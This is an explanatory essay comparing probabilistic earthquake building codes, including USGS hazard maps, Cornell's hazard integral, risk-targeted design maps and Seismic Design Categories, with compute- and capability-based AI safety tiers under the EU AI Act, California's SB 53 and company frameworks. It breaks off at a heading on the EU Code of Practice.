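# Basing AI safety tiers on explicit probabilities, as earthquake codes do

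## What it means to base safety requirements on probabilities

An earthquake code is a set of building rules that specify how much shaking a new building must withstand. That figure comes from maps showing scientists' estimates of how likely shaking of a given strength is. In the United States, the US Geological Survey (USGS) produces the maps. According to USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?*, more than 20,000 local governments use building codes that draw on them. Residents can find out which probability their code's requirements are based on, such as a 10% chance that shaking at a site will exceed the specified level within 50 years.

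Laws and company policies also sort advanced AI systems into grades, based on how much computation went into training them or what dangerous things they can do, and set stricter requirements for the higher grades. Most do not specify how likely the harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with older safety-critical industries such as aviation, which set their limits by both the severity and the likelihood of harm. Could AI rules, like an earthquake code, tie each grade of requirements to a stated probability of a specific harm?

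### Hazard, risk and exceedance

In earthquake engineering, hazard is how often a damaging condition of a given strength occurs at a place, regardless of what is there to damage. Risk is how likely harm of a given size is, which also depends on how vulnerable the exposed people and property are. USGS's *Introduction to the National Seismic Hazard Maps* explains the difference with two towns beside the same fault. Town A's buildings can withstand shaking and Town B's cannot, so the towns have the same hazard but different risks. Town B can lower its risk by building better or moving, but it cannot change the fault.

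In an earthquake code, "10% in 50 years" is the probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level, not the probability that a building there will collapse. Depending on how well it is built, a structure may survive shaking well above the level in the code or fail below it. Engineers describe this separately as fragility, the probability that a structure fails given the strength of the shaking.

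Because shaking varies in strength, designers need the exceedance probability, which is the chance that shaking passes a stated level within a stated period. A hazard curve plots the yearly rate of exceedance against the level exceeded, and it slopes downwards because strong shaking is rarer than weak shaking. Mapmakers choose one probability for the whole map, then use these curves to show the shaking that goes with it at each place. In a USGS example, a map for a 5% chance of exceedance in 50 years shows a peak acceleration between 4% and 8% of gravity for an imaginary Nowhere City.

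A hazard curve for AI would have the size of the harm, in deaths or dollars, on the horizontal axis and the yearly rate of harm at least that large on the vertical axis. Regulators in other industries already use graphs like this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reproduces one that plots numbers of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents with that many deaths or more. Strictly, such a curve shows risk rather than hazard, because the number of deaths depends on how well the victims could defend themselves, whereas an earthquake hazard curve measures only ground shaking.

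### From a yearly rate to a return period

To turn a yearly rate into a probability over several years, USGS assumes that exceedances follow the Poisson law: they arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Multiply the rate by the number of years and the result is the expected number of exceedances, n. Under the Poisson law the chance of having none at all is exp(−n). The chance of at least one is whatever remains:

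P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

Code writers usually start from the probability and calculate the yearly rate from it. For a 10% chance in 50 years, exp(−50 × rate) has to equal 0.90, so 50 × rate is 0.105 and the rate is about 0.0021 a year. The return period is one divided by the yearly rate, or about 475 years. A 2% chance in 50 years gives a rate of about 0.0004 a year and a return period of about 2,475 years. At probabilities this low, dividing the probability by the number of years gives nearly the same rate, since 2% over 50 years is 0.04% a year.

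Earthquakes don't follow the timetable that the term "return period" suggests. Shaking at the 475-year level could occur twice in a decade or not at all for a thousand years, and the chance of exceeding that level at least once in any given 475 years is about 63%. Similarly, a 10% chance in 50 years becomes about 65% in 500 years, not 100%, a error USGS addresses in its technical answers. A house on a 100-year floodplain has a 39% chance of a flood that size within 50 years, roughly four times the chance of shaking at the 475-year level.

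Even earthquake records need adjusting to satisfy the independence assumption. Aftershocks depend on the main shock, so seismologists remove them from the record before estimating the earthquake rate. USGS acknowledges that aftershocks still cause damage that has to be repaired, and that how the hazard model should treat them remains unsettled.

### Chance and ignorance

A hazard curve reflects two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance variation in the events themselves. Even a model with the correct long-run rate for a fault cannot predict the date of the next rupture. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. For instance, seismologists disagree about the equations for how shaking weakens with distance. More data can settle that kind of disagreement, but it does not reduce the chance variation.

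A hazard curve can show both chance and the limits of experts' knowledge. *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) presents one for L'Aquila, in a highly seismic part of central Italy, as three lines: a middle estimate, with the 5th and 95th percentiles on either side. Each line describes chance, and the gap between the lines shows how uncertain the experts are. To get this spread, modellers lay out the competing models as branches of a "logic tree" and give each branch a weight. In one version of its national model, for example, USGS gave 50% weight to the view that big earthquakes near New Madrid, in the central United States, come in clusters.

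The difference matters for AI because there is no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate a rate. Most of the uncertainty about the rate is therefore epistemic, and the lines on an AI hazard curve would be far apart. A limit of "no more than 1% a year" would need to specify which line it applies to, since a system might be well under the limit on the middle estimate but far over it on the 95th percentile.

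### Tiers and triggers

A tier is a category of systems with its own safety requirements. A trigger is the measurable condition that puts a system in a tier.

Earthquake codes also have tiers. Eurocode 8, the European standard for earthquake-resistant design, sorts structures into consequence classes by how serious their failure would be. *What are the important changes in the new Eurocode 8?* (Bisch, 2025), written by the chairman of the responsible committee, gives these return periods for buildings, from the lowest class (CC1) to the highest (CC3-b). The percentages convert each period into a chance of exceedance in 50 years.

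| Damage the design must not go beyond | CC1 | CC2 | CC3-a | CC3-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, economic to repair | 50 years (63%) | 60 years (57%) | 60 years (57%) | 100 years (39%) |
| Significant, no collapse | 250 years (18%) | 475 years (10%) | 800 years (6%) | 1,600 years (3%) |
| Near collapse | 800 years (6%) | 1,600 years (3%) | 2,500 years (2%) | 5,000 years (1%) |

The designer of an ordinary building, which belongs in CC2, has to keep damage within the "significant" limit under 475-year shaking. For a CC3-b building, the same limit applies under 1,600-year shaking, which is less than a third as likely in 50 years. An outsider can therefore state the difference between tiers in numbers and object to it. Each country may choose its own values. The new edition is now coming into force. *Eurocode 8* (2026), from the national standards body BSI, is the British version of the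 part on buildings, and BSI will withdraw the old version on 30 March 2028.

AI tiers have the same outward form. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise to define "systemic risk tiers" and describe the safeguards each would require. (The Code uses "trigger points" more narrowly, for the moments when a company runs a quick extra round of tests.) CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must fix the tiers in advance.

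Safety tiers differ in what triggers them. A compute threshold depends on the number of operations used to train a model. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, usually as judged by tests. OpenAI's April 2025 framework rates a model "High" for cyber risk if, among other things, it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

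A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability of a harm of a given size. Koessler and colleagues suggest one form, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This example limits uplift, the increase in risk caused by access to an AI system relative to a stated baseline. A threshold needs both X and Y. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which gives a size of harm but no probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company only partial credit for this definition because it is loose and has no explicit link to the company's capability thresholds.

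Koessler and colleagues treat compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest to measure, and a developer can know the figure before training starts, but it is the weakest indicator of harm. Measuring capabilities requires testing. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a system, what access they have and how well society has prepared. Suppose a company keeps one copy of a model behind a monitored service and releases another for anyone to download and modify. Both copies start with the same capabilities, so a capability threshold alone would put them in the same tier, although the second may be much more dangerous. The same problem arose in the example of Town A and Town B. Developers can also game proxies, a problem that Ziosi and colleagues raise about classification schemes in general. For example, a developer might stop training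 just short of a compute threshold.

### Direct and indirect use of a probability

A safety requirement can use a probability directly or indirectly. In direct use, the law or policy states a maximum probability, and somebody has to show that the estimated risk stays within it before going ahead. For example, under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In indirect use, experts start from an acceptable probability, work out which simpler, measurable condition corresponds to it, and write that condition into the rule. An inspector can then check the condition without estimating probabilities.

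Earthquake codes combine direct and indirect use of probabilities. Engineers use them indirectly, designing for a specified level of shaking and leaving the seismology to others. But the return period behind that level is public, so a critic can argue that 475 years is too short for a school without reconstructing how the level was calculated. An AI rule could in principle do the same by using a simple capability test to trigger safety requirements and publishing the probability behind the test.

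For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using AI risk thresholds mainly indirectly, to set capability thresholds, because AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide a release on their own. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which maps how a capability could lead to harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would cross the threshold without new safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Direct use lets a company choose whichever safeguards reduce risk most cheaply and lets a regulator hold cyber and biological dangers to the same limit, but it also rewards companies for producing low estimates.

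This indirect approach still relies on the bad estimates, but it uses them earlier, to set the triggers. An error in one risk model can then misplace a trigger for every system the rule covers.

Anterola and colleagues recently tried the indirect route. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the probability of success and the harm per success, both with and without AI, then add up the differences across attack types. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage. If AI raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, expected damage rises from $20 million to $30 million, an uplift of $10 million. The method is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber figures as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

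An earthquake map is based on exceedance probability, the chance that shaking will exceed a given level within a given period, rather than on expected harm. Ten deaths every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 10,000 deaths have the same expected toll, but only the second carries any chance of more than ten deaths in a year. A society may well want stricter rules for the second.

Specialists have applied the earthquake method to tsunamis and volcanoes, and *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) adapts it to power grids, where the hazard is the grid's electrical frequency straying too far from normal. The method assumes that events occur at a roughly steady rate, which is harder to defend for AI because the systems and the ways people use them can change substantially within the period a probability covers. It also assumes that the hazard does not react to defences, as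 a fault does not react to stronger buildings. This is doubtful for AI too, because an attacker who meets a stronger safeguard can pick another target or another AI system.

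## How an earthquake hazard map becomes a building requirement

In the United States, four bodies in turn convert knowledge about faults into rules for builders. USGS estimates how often shaking of each strength will occur at each place. The Building Seismic Safety Council, with funding from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), decides how designers should use those estimates and publishes the result as the NEHRP Provisions, named after the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program. The American Society of Civil Engineers adapts the Provisions into its standard, ASCE 7. The International Code Council then incorporates ASCE 7 into the International Building Code, which engineers use in most American municipalities. The early steps use probabilities, but by the end a builder may see only a letter from A to F.

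### Cornell's method

Until the late 1960s, seismologists often gave engineers a single figure for a site, such as its "maximum credible" intensity of shaking. Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, objected that these figures were badly defined and that even a well-defined one didn't show how quickly the danger falls as a building gets stronger. Someone weighing the cost of thicker walls against the chance of losing the building needs to know the danger across a range of strengths. Cornell also suspected that seismologists gave more cautious figures for more important projects. This would mix an estimate of shaking with a decision about how much danger to accept, which Cornell thought the engineer should make.

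The method Cornell proposed, now called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, starts with a list of earthquake sources. The analyst represents a mapped fault as a line and can represent a distant cluster of earthquakes as a point. Where deep soil hides the faults, the analyst draws an area and treats an earthquake as equally likely anywhere inside it.

Each source needs a rate, meaning the average yearly number of earthquakes above some minimum magnitude, and a distribution of magnitudes. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular way, which seismologists call the Gutenberg–Richter law:

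log₁₀ n = a − b × m

Here n is the number of earthquakes larger than magnitude m, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1 or a little below it. If b is exactly 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. An analyst can therefore estimate the rate of large earthquakes from a record of mostly small ones. Cornell warned that there was too little data on the largest earthquakes to confirm this assumption or any other. USGS still uses the law but cuts it off at a maximum magnitude, typically near 8 for earthquakes away from known faults.

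The analyst also needs an equation that predicts shaking at the site from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. One that Cornell used, for firm ground in southern California, adds about 1.5 units of intensity for each extra unit of magnitude and takes off about 1.7 units each time the distance doubles. (The units are those of the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades shaking by its effects on people and buildings.)

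### The hazard integral

The calculation combines these ingredients into one yearly rate for each level of shaking:

λ(a) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(A > a | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dm dr

- λ(a) is the yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds the level a.
- νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes from source i above the minimum magnitude.
- fᵢ(m) is the probability density of their magnitudes, usually from the Gutenberg–Richter law.
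- fᵢ(r) is the probability density of their distances from the site.
- P(A > a | m, r) is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than a.

The double integral averages that last chance over every magnitude and distance the source could produce. Multiplying by νᵢ turns the average into a yearly rate, and the Σ adds up the rates from all the sources. The rates can be added because independent Poisson processes combine into a Poisson process whose rate is their sum. Cornell's 1968 model assumed that magnitude and distance determined the shaking exactly, so P(A > a | m, r) was always 0 or 1. Later versions allow for scatter, since two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a site very differently. In *Quantitative Seismic Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2018) gives the "cocktail-napkin" version that Cornell, her late husband, used to describe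 the model, which sums over the length of each fault and then over all the faults.

Suppose two earthquake sources affect a site. Source A produces 0.05 earthquakes a year above magnitude 5. With b equal to 1, one in a hundred of these reaches magnitude 7. Suppose only those can shake the site harder than 0.4 g (40% of the acceleration of gravity), and only half of them happen close enough to do it. Each earthquake from source A then has a 0.5% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.4 g, so the source contributes 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 exceedances a year. Source B is a nearby fault that ruptures once in 500 years on average, or 0.002 times a year, but each rupture has a 10% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.4 g. It contributes 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 exceedances a year.

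The total is 0.00045 a year, which is a return period of about 2,200 years, or a 2.2% chance of at least one exceedance in 50 years. Repeating the sum for 0.1 g, 0.2 g and so on gives the site's hazard curve.

Source A has 25 times as many earthquakes as source B, yet the two contribute almost equally to the 2.2% total. Seismologists call this breakdown by source "disaggregation", and it also shows which errors would matter. If source B ruptures twice as often as geologists believe, the total rises to 3.2%.

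One of Cornell's examples includes a fault with no recorded earthquakes. Cornell gave it the same activity rate as a geologically similar fault farther away, and with that rate it accounts for about 40% of the yearly rate of exceeding a given acceleration. Forecasters of AI disasters also have to estimate rates without a record of past events, but they have no well-studied similar case to take a rate from.

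### Rival models and logic trees

When experts disagree about an input to the calculation, the analyst puts the competing models on separate branches of a logic tree, runs the whole calculation along every path through the tree, and takes a weighted average of the results. The weights at each fork add up to 1.

The evidence about source B might be split, with 70% of the weight on a rate of 0.002 a year and 30% on 0.006. With the lower rate, shaking at the site exceeds 0.4 g at a total rate of 0.00045 a year. With the higher rate, the total is 0.00085. The weighted average is 0.00057 a year, or about a 2.8% chance in 50 years. The higher rate for source B contributes nearly half of that average, despite having only 30% of the weight.

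American codes use the mean curve. Petersen, Shumway and colleagues (2023), in *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model*, caution that outliers can shift the mean considerably, especially towards the high end. In the several cities for which they calculated the spread, the 95th-percentile shaking at the 2%-in-50-years level was typically two or three times the 5th-percentile shaking. The uncertainty in the rate of exceedance can reach a factor of ten.

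USGS sets the weights using both data and expert judgement. It weights rival models equally when it sees no reason to prefer one, and otherwise uses splits such as one-third to two-thirds or 20% to 80%. Scientists have no recordings from the Seattle area of a great earthquake on the Cascadia subduction zone, the offshore fault where one plate slides under another. USGS therefore gave half the weight there to an amplification model that draws on computer simulations of a magnitude 9 earthquake, more than it would normally give to simulated data. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, it gave a quarter of the weight to a new model of how thick sediments alter shaking, partly because the model was new. Petersen and colleagues expect that weight to rise as more studies come in.

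### From hazard curves to a national map

To make a map, an analyst repeats the calculation over a grid of points and reads every hazard curve at the same probability. Cornell foresaw such maps in 1968, when regional maps already existed but few came with an explanation of what their numbers meant. He favored the new maps mainly because every assumption would be explicit, consistent across regions, and open to review. He expected that it would still be very difficult to decide which earthquake sources were active and how active they were.

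USGS's *2023 50-State Long-term National Seismic Hazard Model* describes the current American model, which replaced models from 2018 for the 48 adjoining states, 2007 for Alaska and 2001 for Hawaii. Its two main parts are an earthquake rupture forecast, which gives the places, sizes and rates of future earthquakes, and a set of ground-motion models, which predict the shaking from each. For the 48 states, the forecast draws on a catalogue of 66,272 earthquakes going back to 1568. In the western states it includes about 1,000 fault sections, some 350 more than the last version but still only about half of the faults geologists have mapped. USGS leaves out earthquakes caused by injecting wastewater underground because their rates can change quickly.

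Buildings sway at different natural rhythms, so USGS calculates hazard curves for 21 of these rhythms. A low, stiff building responds most to shaking that repeats about every 0.2 seconds, and a taller one to slower shaking that repeats every second or more. USGS calculates each curve for eight soil types, since soft ground can amplify the motion. The published map of peak acceleration assumes firm rock, and USGS warns that the local hazard may be greater than the map shows.

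Some estimates changed dramatically in 2023. For short-period shaking with a 2% chance of exceedance in 50 years, Petersen and colleagues compared the new values with the old:

| City | Previous model | 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchorage | 1.55 g | 3.36 g |
| Los Angeles | 2.07 g | 2.15 g |
| New York | 0.25 g | 0.43 g |
| Salt Lake City | 1.71 g | 1.65 g |

New York's estimate rose mostly because the modellers changed the b-value and how they assigned magnitudes to the region's sparse earthquakes. In an area with few earthquakes, moving a handful of them across the minimum magnitude can change the estimate considerably.

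USGS revised the model again on 18 August 2026. Altekruse, Powers and Milner (2026), in *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values*, list six changes. Three affect mainly the central and eastern states or their border with the West:

- The revision changes how the model expresses uncertainty about shaking where it combines eastern and western ground-motion models.
- It restores earlier weights for the models that spread past earthquakes across the central and eastern states.
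- It updates the adjustment for the softest soils in those states.

The revision also corrects some earthquake rates, mostly on a few eastern faults, and changes the treatment of magnitude 7 to 8 ruptures on Alaska's large offshore fault. For Hawaii, it bases all its outputs on rates from the full earthquake catalogue, including aftershocks. The 2023 model had already made that change for the other states, where it uses the catalogue without aftershocks to estimate where earthquakes cluster and the full catalogue to estimate how many occur.

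None of this is yet a requirement for builders. The current edition of the standard, ASCE 7-22, uses the 2018 model, and California adopted that edition in its 2025 building code, according to GEI Consultants. The 2023 model is a candidate for the 2026 NEHRP Provisions. The Earthquake Engineering Research Institute expects those provisions to feed into ASCE 7-28 and then the 2030 International Building Code, according to its conference notice *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*. So an estimate from 2023 would take about seven years to reach the model code, and longer to become a requirement where local governments are slow to adopt that code.

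### From equal hazard to equal risk

Early editions of the NEHRP Provisions mapped shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The 1997 edition switched to 2%, after critics complained that 10% was too lax in the central and eastern states, where damaging earthquakes are rare but can be severe. It called the new level the "maximum considered earthquake", although stronger shaking is possible. Engineers judged that a building designed to the Provisions could withstand at least 1.5 times its design shaking before collapsing, so the Provisions set the design level at two-thirds of the mapped value.

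Designing for equal hazard still did not make buildings equally safe. Suppose shaking exceeds 0.4 g at a rate of 0.00045 a year at each of two sites, so a map drawn for that rate shows them as identical. Shaking exceeds 0.8 g at a rate of 0.0001 a year at the first site and 0.0002 at the second. Suppose also that one in five buildings of a certain design would collapse in any shaking above 0.4 g, and the other four only above 0.8 g. The collapse rate is then 0.2 × 0.00045 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00017 a year at the first site, or about 0.8% in 50 years, and 0.00025 a year at the second, or about 1.2%.

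Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, worked out a correction. In place of the two kinds of building in the example, they used a continuous fragility curve and combined it with the hazard curve in what engineers call the risk integral:

P(collapse in a year) = ∫ P(SA > c) f(c) dc

SA is the spectral acceleration, which measures how strongly an earthquake shakes a building with a given natural period. The first term under the integral is the yearly chance that SA exceeds c, which comes from the hazard curve. The second, f(c), is the probability density of the building's capacity, the level of shaking at which it collapses. Nobody knows this capacity exactly, because it depends on the quality of the construction and on details of the earthquake other than its peak strength.

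Luco and colleagues assumed that the logarithm of the capacity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. They set the curve's position by assuming that a building has a 10% chance of collapse under the maximum considered shaking. That figure came partly from computer simulations of typical buildings that met the code. Together, these assumptions put the median capacity at about 2.8 times the maximum considered shaking. They also imply about a 4% chance of collapse at the design level, which is two-thirds as strong.

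Luco and colleagues then compared two sites with similar mapped shaking, one in the San Francisco Bay Area and one near Memphis. Buildings designed for the 2%-in-50-years level had a 1.1% chance of collapse in 50 years at the Bay Area site and a 0.7% chance at the Memphis site, mainly because the hazard curves had different shapes. Elsewhere in the country the chances differed by almost a factor of four. To equalise them, they raised or lowered the mapped shaking at each place until the calculated chance of collapse was 1% in 50 years. The Bay Area value rose slightly, from 1.38 g to 1.44 g, and the Memphis value fell from 1.29 g to 1.04 g.

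ASCE 7-10 adopted maps of this kind, and they entered the International Building Code in 2012. The target in ASCE 7 is still a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, and the 10% is the chance of collapse if the maximum considered shaking occurs. The 1% accounts for how rare that shaking is, as well as the smaller chance of collapse in weaker shaking and the larger chance in stronger shaking.

Luco and colleagues chose the 1% target because it was roughly the average for buildings in the western United States that met the existing code, and they asked the rest of the country to match it. They did not derive the number from how many deaths the public would accept, which other industries and countries have tried to determine directly. The guide for designing highway bridges is adopting 1.5% in 75 years, which is the same yearly rate.

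Adding fragility to the calculation also adds another set of assumptions that could be wrong. Luco and colleagues tried spreads of 0.6 and 1.0 as well as 0.8, and the maps hardly changed overall. The correction was more sensitive to the 10% assumption. The maps also use one generic fragility curve for all buildings everywhere. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) cites research suggesting that this may leave too little margin where the local geology differs greatly from the conditions the curve is based on.

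### The cap near active faults

In some of the most dangerous places, the code does not use the 1% target. Close to a very active fault, the probabilistic calculation can give shaking much stronger than geologists expect from the fault's characteristic earthquake. The committee that wrote the 1997 maps preferred to design for that earthquake directly. Engineers therefore also calculate a "deterministic" value, which ignores how often the earthquake happens, and use it wherever it is lower than the probabilistic one. Under the 2020 NEHRP Provisions, the deterministic value is the highest 84th-percentile prediction of shaking at the site from any known fault in the region.

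Luco and colleagues found that the cap then in force cut mapped values to as little as 0.4 times the uncapped ones in places along the California coast and near New Madrid. The 1997 approach offered a physical reason for the limit, whereas earlier editions had simply truncated values near major California faults at about half the calculated hazard. Even so, an ordinary building beside such a fault can have more than a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. In *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses*, Cook, Liel and colleagues (2019) estimated that design values at the capped sites they studied were up to 30% lower than the risk target would require, and that expected losses were up to 40% higher.

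The exception is public, and an engineer can calculate its effect. But someone who knew only the 1% headline figure would misjudge the risk to buildings in some of the places where earthquakes are most likely.

### From shaking to a Seismic Design Category

So far, each place has its own number for shaking. An engineer then combines the shaking at the site with the importance of the building to assign the building to a tier.

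ASCE 7 sorts buildings by importance into four Risk Categories, which STRUCTURE magazine describes as follows. Category I includes barns and unoccupied storage buildings, whose failure would endanger few people. Category II covers most homes, shops and offices. Category III includes schools, theatres and other buildings that hold many people, as well as some that contain hazardous materials. Category IV includes hospitals, fire stations and police stations, which a community needs after a disaster. The name is a little misleading, since the categories are based on the consequences of failure, not its likelihood.

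For the shaking, the engineer takes the risk-targeted values for short-period and one-second motion, adjusts them for the soil and multiplies them by two-thirds. A table then converts the short-period result into a Seismic Design Category. An older military manual in the Unified Facilities Criteria series sets the steps at 0.167, 0.33 and 0.50 g, and ASCE 7 still uses them:

| Short-period design shaking | Risk Categories I to III | Risk Category IV |
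|---|---|---|
| Below 0.167 g | A | A |
| 0.167 g to below 0.33 g | B | C |
| 0.33 g to below 0.50 g | C | D |
| 0.50 g or more | D | D |

A similar table covers one-second shaking, and the stricter of the two results applies. Bentley's software manual *Seismic Design Category (Section 11.6)* gives a separate rule for the most hazardous sites. Where the mapped one-second shaking is 0.75 g or more, buildings in Risk Categories I to III are assigned directly to category E, and those in Risk Category IV to category F.

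At a site where the soil-adjusted values are 0.60 g for short-period shaking and 0.18 g for one-second shaking, the design values are two-thirds of these, or 0.40 g and 0.12 g. An office there falls in category C by the short-period table and B by the one-second table, so it belongs in C, the stricter of the two. A hospital on the same site falls in D and C, so it belongs in D.

The requirements build up from one category to the next. The main additions are:

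| Category | What the engineer has to do |
|---|---|
| A | Tie the structure together and allow for a small sideways force, 1% of the building's weight |
| B | Calculate earthquake forces for the site; ordinary construction details suffice for most systems |
| C | Use tougher details in concrete frames, and have the ground checked for dangers such as liquefaction |
| D | Use "special" details that let concrete frames and walls bend without breaking; observe height limits on many structural systems |
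| E | Avoid some irregular shapes altogether, and keep off ground that an active fault could tear open |
| F | Meet the rules for E, with lower height limits for some systems |

Even buildings in the low tiers must meet design requirements. For category A, FEMA's *NEHRP Recommended Provisions* (2020) require the connection at the end of each beam to have a strength of at least 5% of the load that the beam puts on its support. In category B, according to BD+C's *FEMA document provides simplified seismic design provisions*, engineers still have to complete a full seismic design, but FEMA has published a shorter guide that leaves out the parts of ASCE 7 that do not apply. For houses, CREW's *Seismic Design Category Maps* direct building professionals to a FEMA publication where they can look up a location's category without calculating probabilities.

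The category determines the type of construction, but the strength of the building still depends on the site's shaking value. The Memphis and Bay Area sites would both fall in category D on the short-period table, with design values of about 0.69 g and 0.96 g before any adjustment for soil. Their engineers would follow the same rules for reinforcing concrete but design for different forces. This reduces, but does not remove, the usual problem with tiers, which is that systems just above and just below a line get very different treatment. A wall that is legal in category C at 0.49 g may still be illegal in D at 0.51 g.

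This system uses probability mostly to set the shaking values. The cut-offs between the lettered categories are one sixth, one third and one half of the acceleration of gravity, which are round fractions with no stated probabilities. If an AI rule were built the same way, readers could not tell from the published probability alone why its cut-offs were chosen.

### Why hospitals get a higher class

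A building's importance affects how strong and stiff it must be, as well as its seismic design category letter. Engineers design schools for forces 25% higher than those for an ordinary building, and hospitals for forces 50% higher. They also limit how far each storey may lean in the design earthquake, typically to 2% of its height in an ordinary building and 1% in a hospital, mostly to protect ceilings, pipes and equipment.

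If a hospital's extra 50% of strength shifted its whole fragility curve to 50% stronger shaking, it would have about a 4% chance of collapse in the maximum considered shaking, based on the figures Luco and colleagues used, compared with 10% for an office. Under the goals described in STRUCTURE magazine, people should be able to leave an ordinary building safely after an earthquake of the kind expected about every 500 years, and a hospital should be fit to occupy immediately. In an earthquake expected about every 2,500 years, the ordinary building should not collapse, and the people in the hospital should still be safe.

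People disagree about whether the code should require more of offices and homes. The seismologist Lucy Jones, formerly of USGS, argues that it produces "disposable buildings", which save their occupants' lives but may be a total financial loss. She says adding 1% to the cost of construction could make a building 50% stronger. The code's defenders reply that preventing all damage would cost more than society has been willing to pay, and that much of the danger comes from old buildings. New design rules don't make those safer unless a local or state law forces their owners to strengthen them. AI rules that applied only to new releases would leave a similar gap, because people can keep using models they have already downloaded.

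In 2018 California's legislature passed a bill to set up a working group on "functional recovery", a standard for how soon a building should be usable again after an earthquake, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it. The committee preparing the 2026 NEHRP Provisions has since taken up the idea, as NIBS's *Community resilience is now at the center of modern model building code* describes. Such a standard would need its own target, because a 1% chance of collapse is a poor guide to how many buildings would stand empty for a year.

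## What today's AI tiers are based on

None of the main AI tiers in force in December 2026 has a stated probability of harm. Some schemes put a figure on the size of the harm, and two companies put figures on how fast AI may speed up its own development. But the AI schemes use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" instead of a probability like the "10% in 50 years" in an earthquake code.

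### Compute and revenue in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". Ten thousand chips that each manage 10^15 useful operations a second would pass that threshold in about 12 days. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it.

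In the Act's preamble, legislators called compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and expected the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changed. In 2023 the Commission explained that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. The threshold was therefore based on the most advanced models at the time and not on an estimate of harm.

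The Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" is also relative, because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If every leading model became twice as dangerous, or half as dangerous, the definition would still cover the same models. An earthquake code written this way would apply its strictest rules to the towns with the strongest shaking, even if that shaking were weak.

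American states set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer is also a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

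New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also combine compute with revenue. New York's legislature first passed a version with a $100 million threshold for a developer's spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced that threshold with a $500 million revenue test, mainly to bring the law closer to California's.

The 10^26 figure has been used before, but it has little justification. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. California's legislature used it again in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, objecting that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were equally dangerous. Experts Newsom then convened advised that compute was the most attractive cost-based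 measure but worked best alongside other measures. In SB 53, the legislature conceded that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

The revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, which may be a good reason to have it, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. Two companies could train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations, and only the one with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework.

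SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The legislature didn't specify how likely such an incident must be for the risk to be "material", so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance per year would qualify. It left the question to large developers, who must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and may use several tiers to do it.

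### The EU Code of Practice

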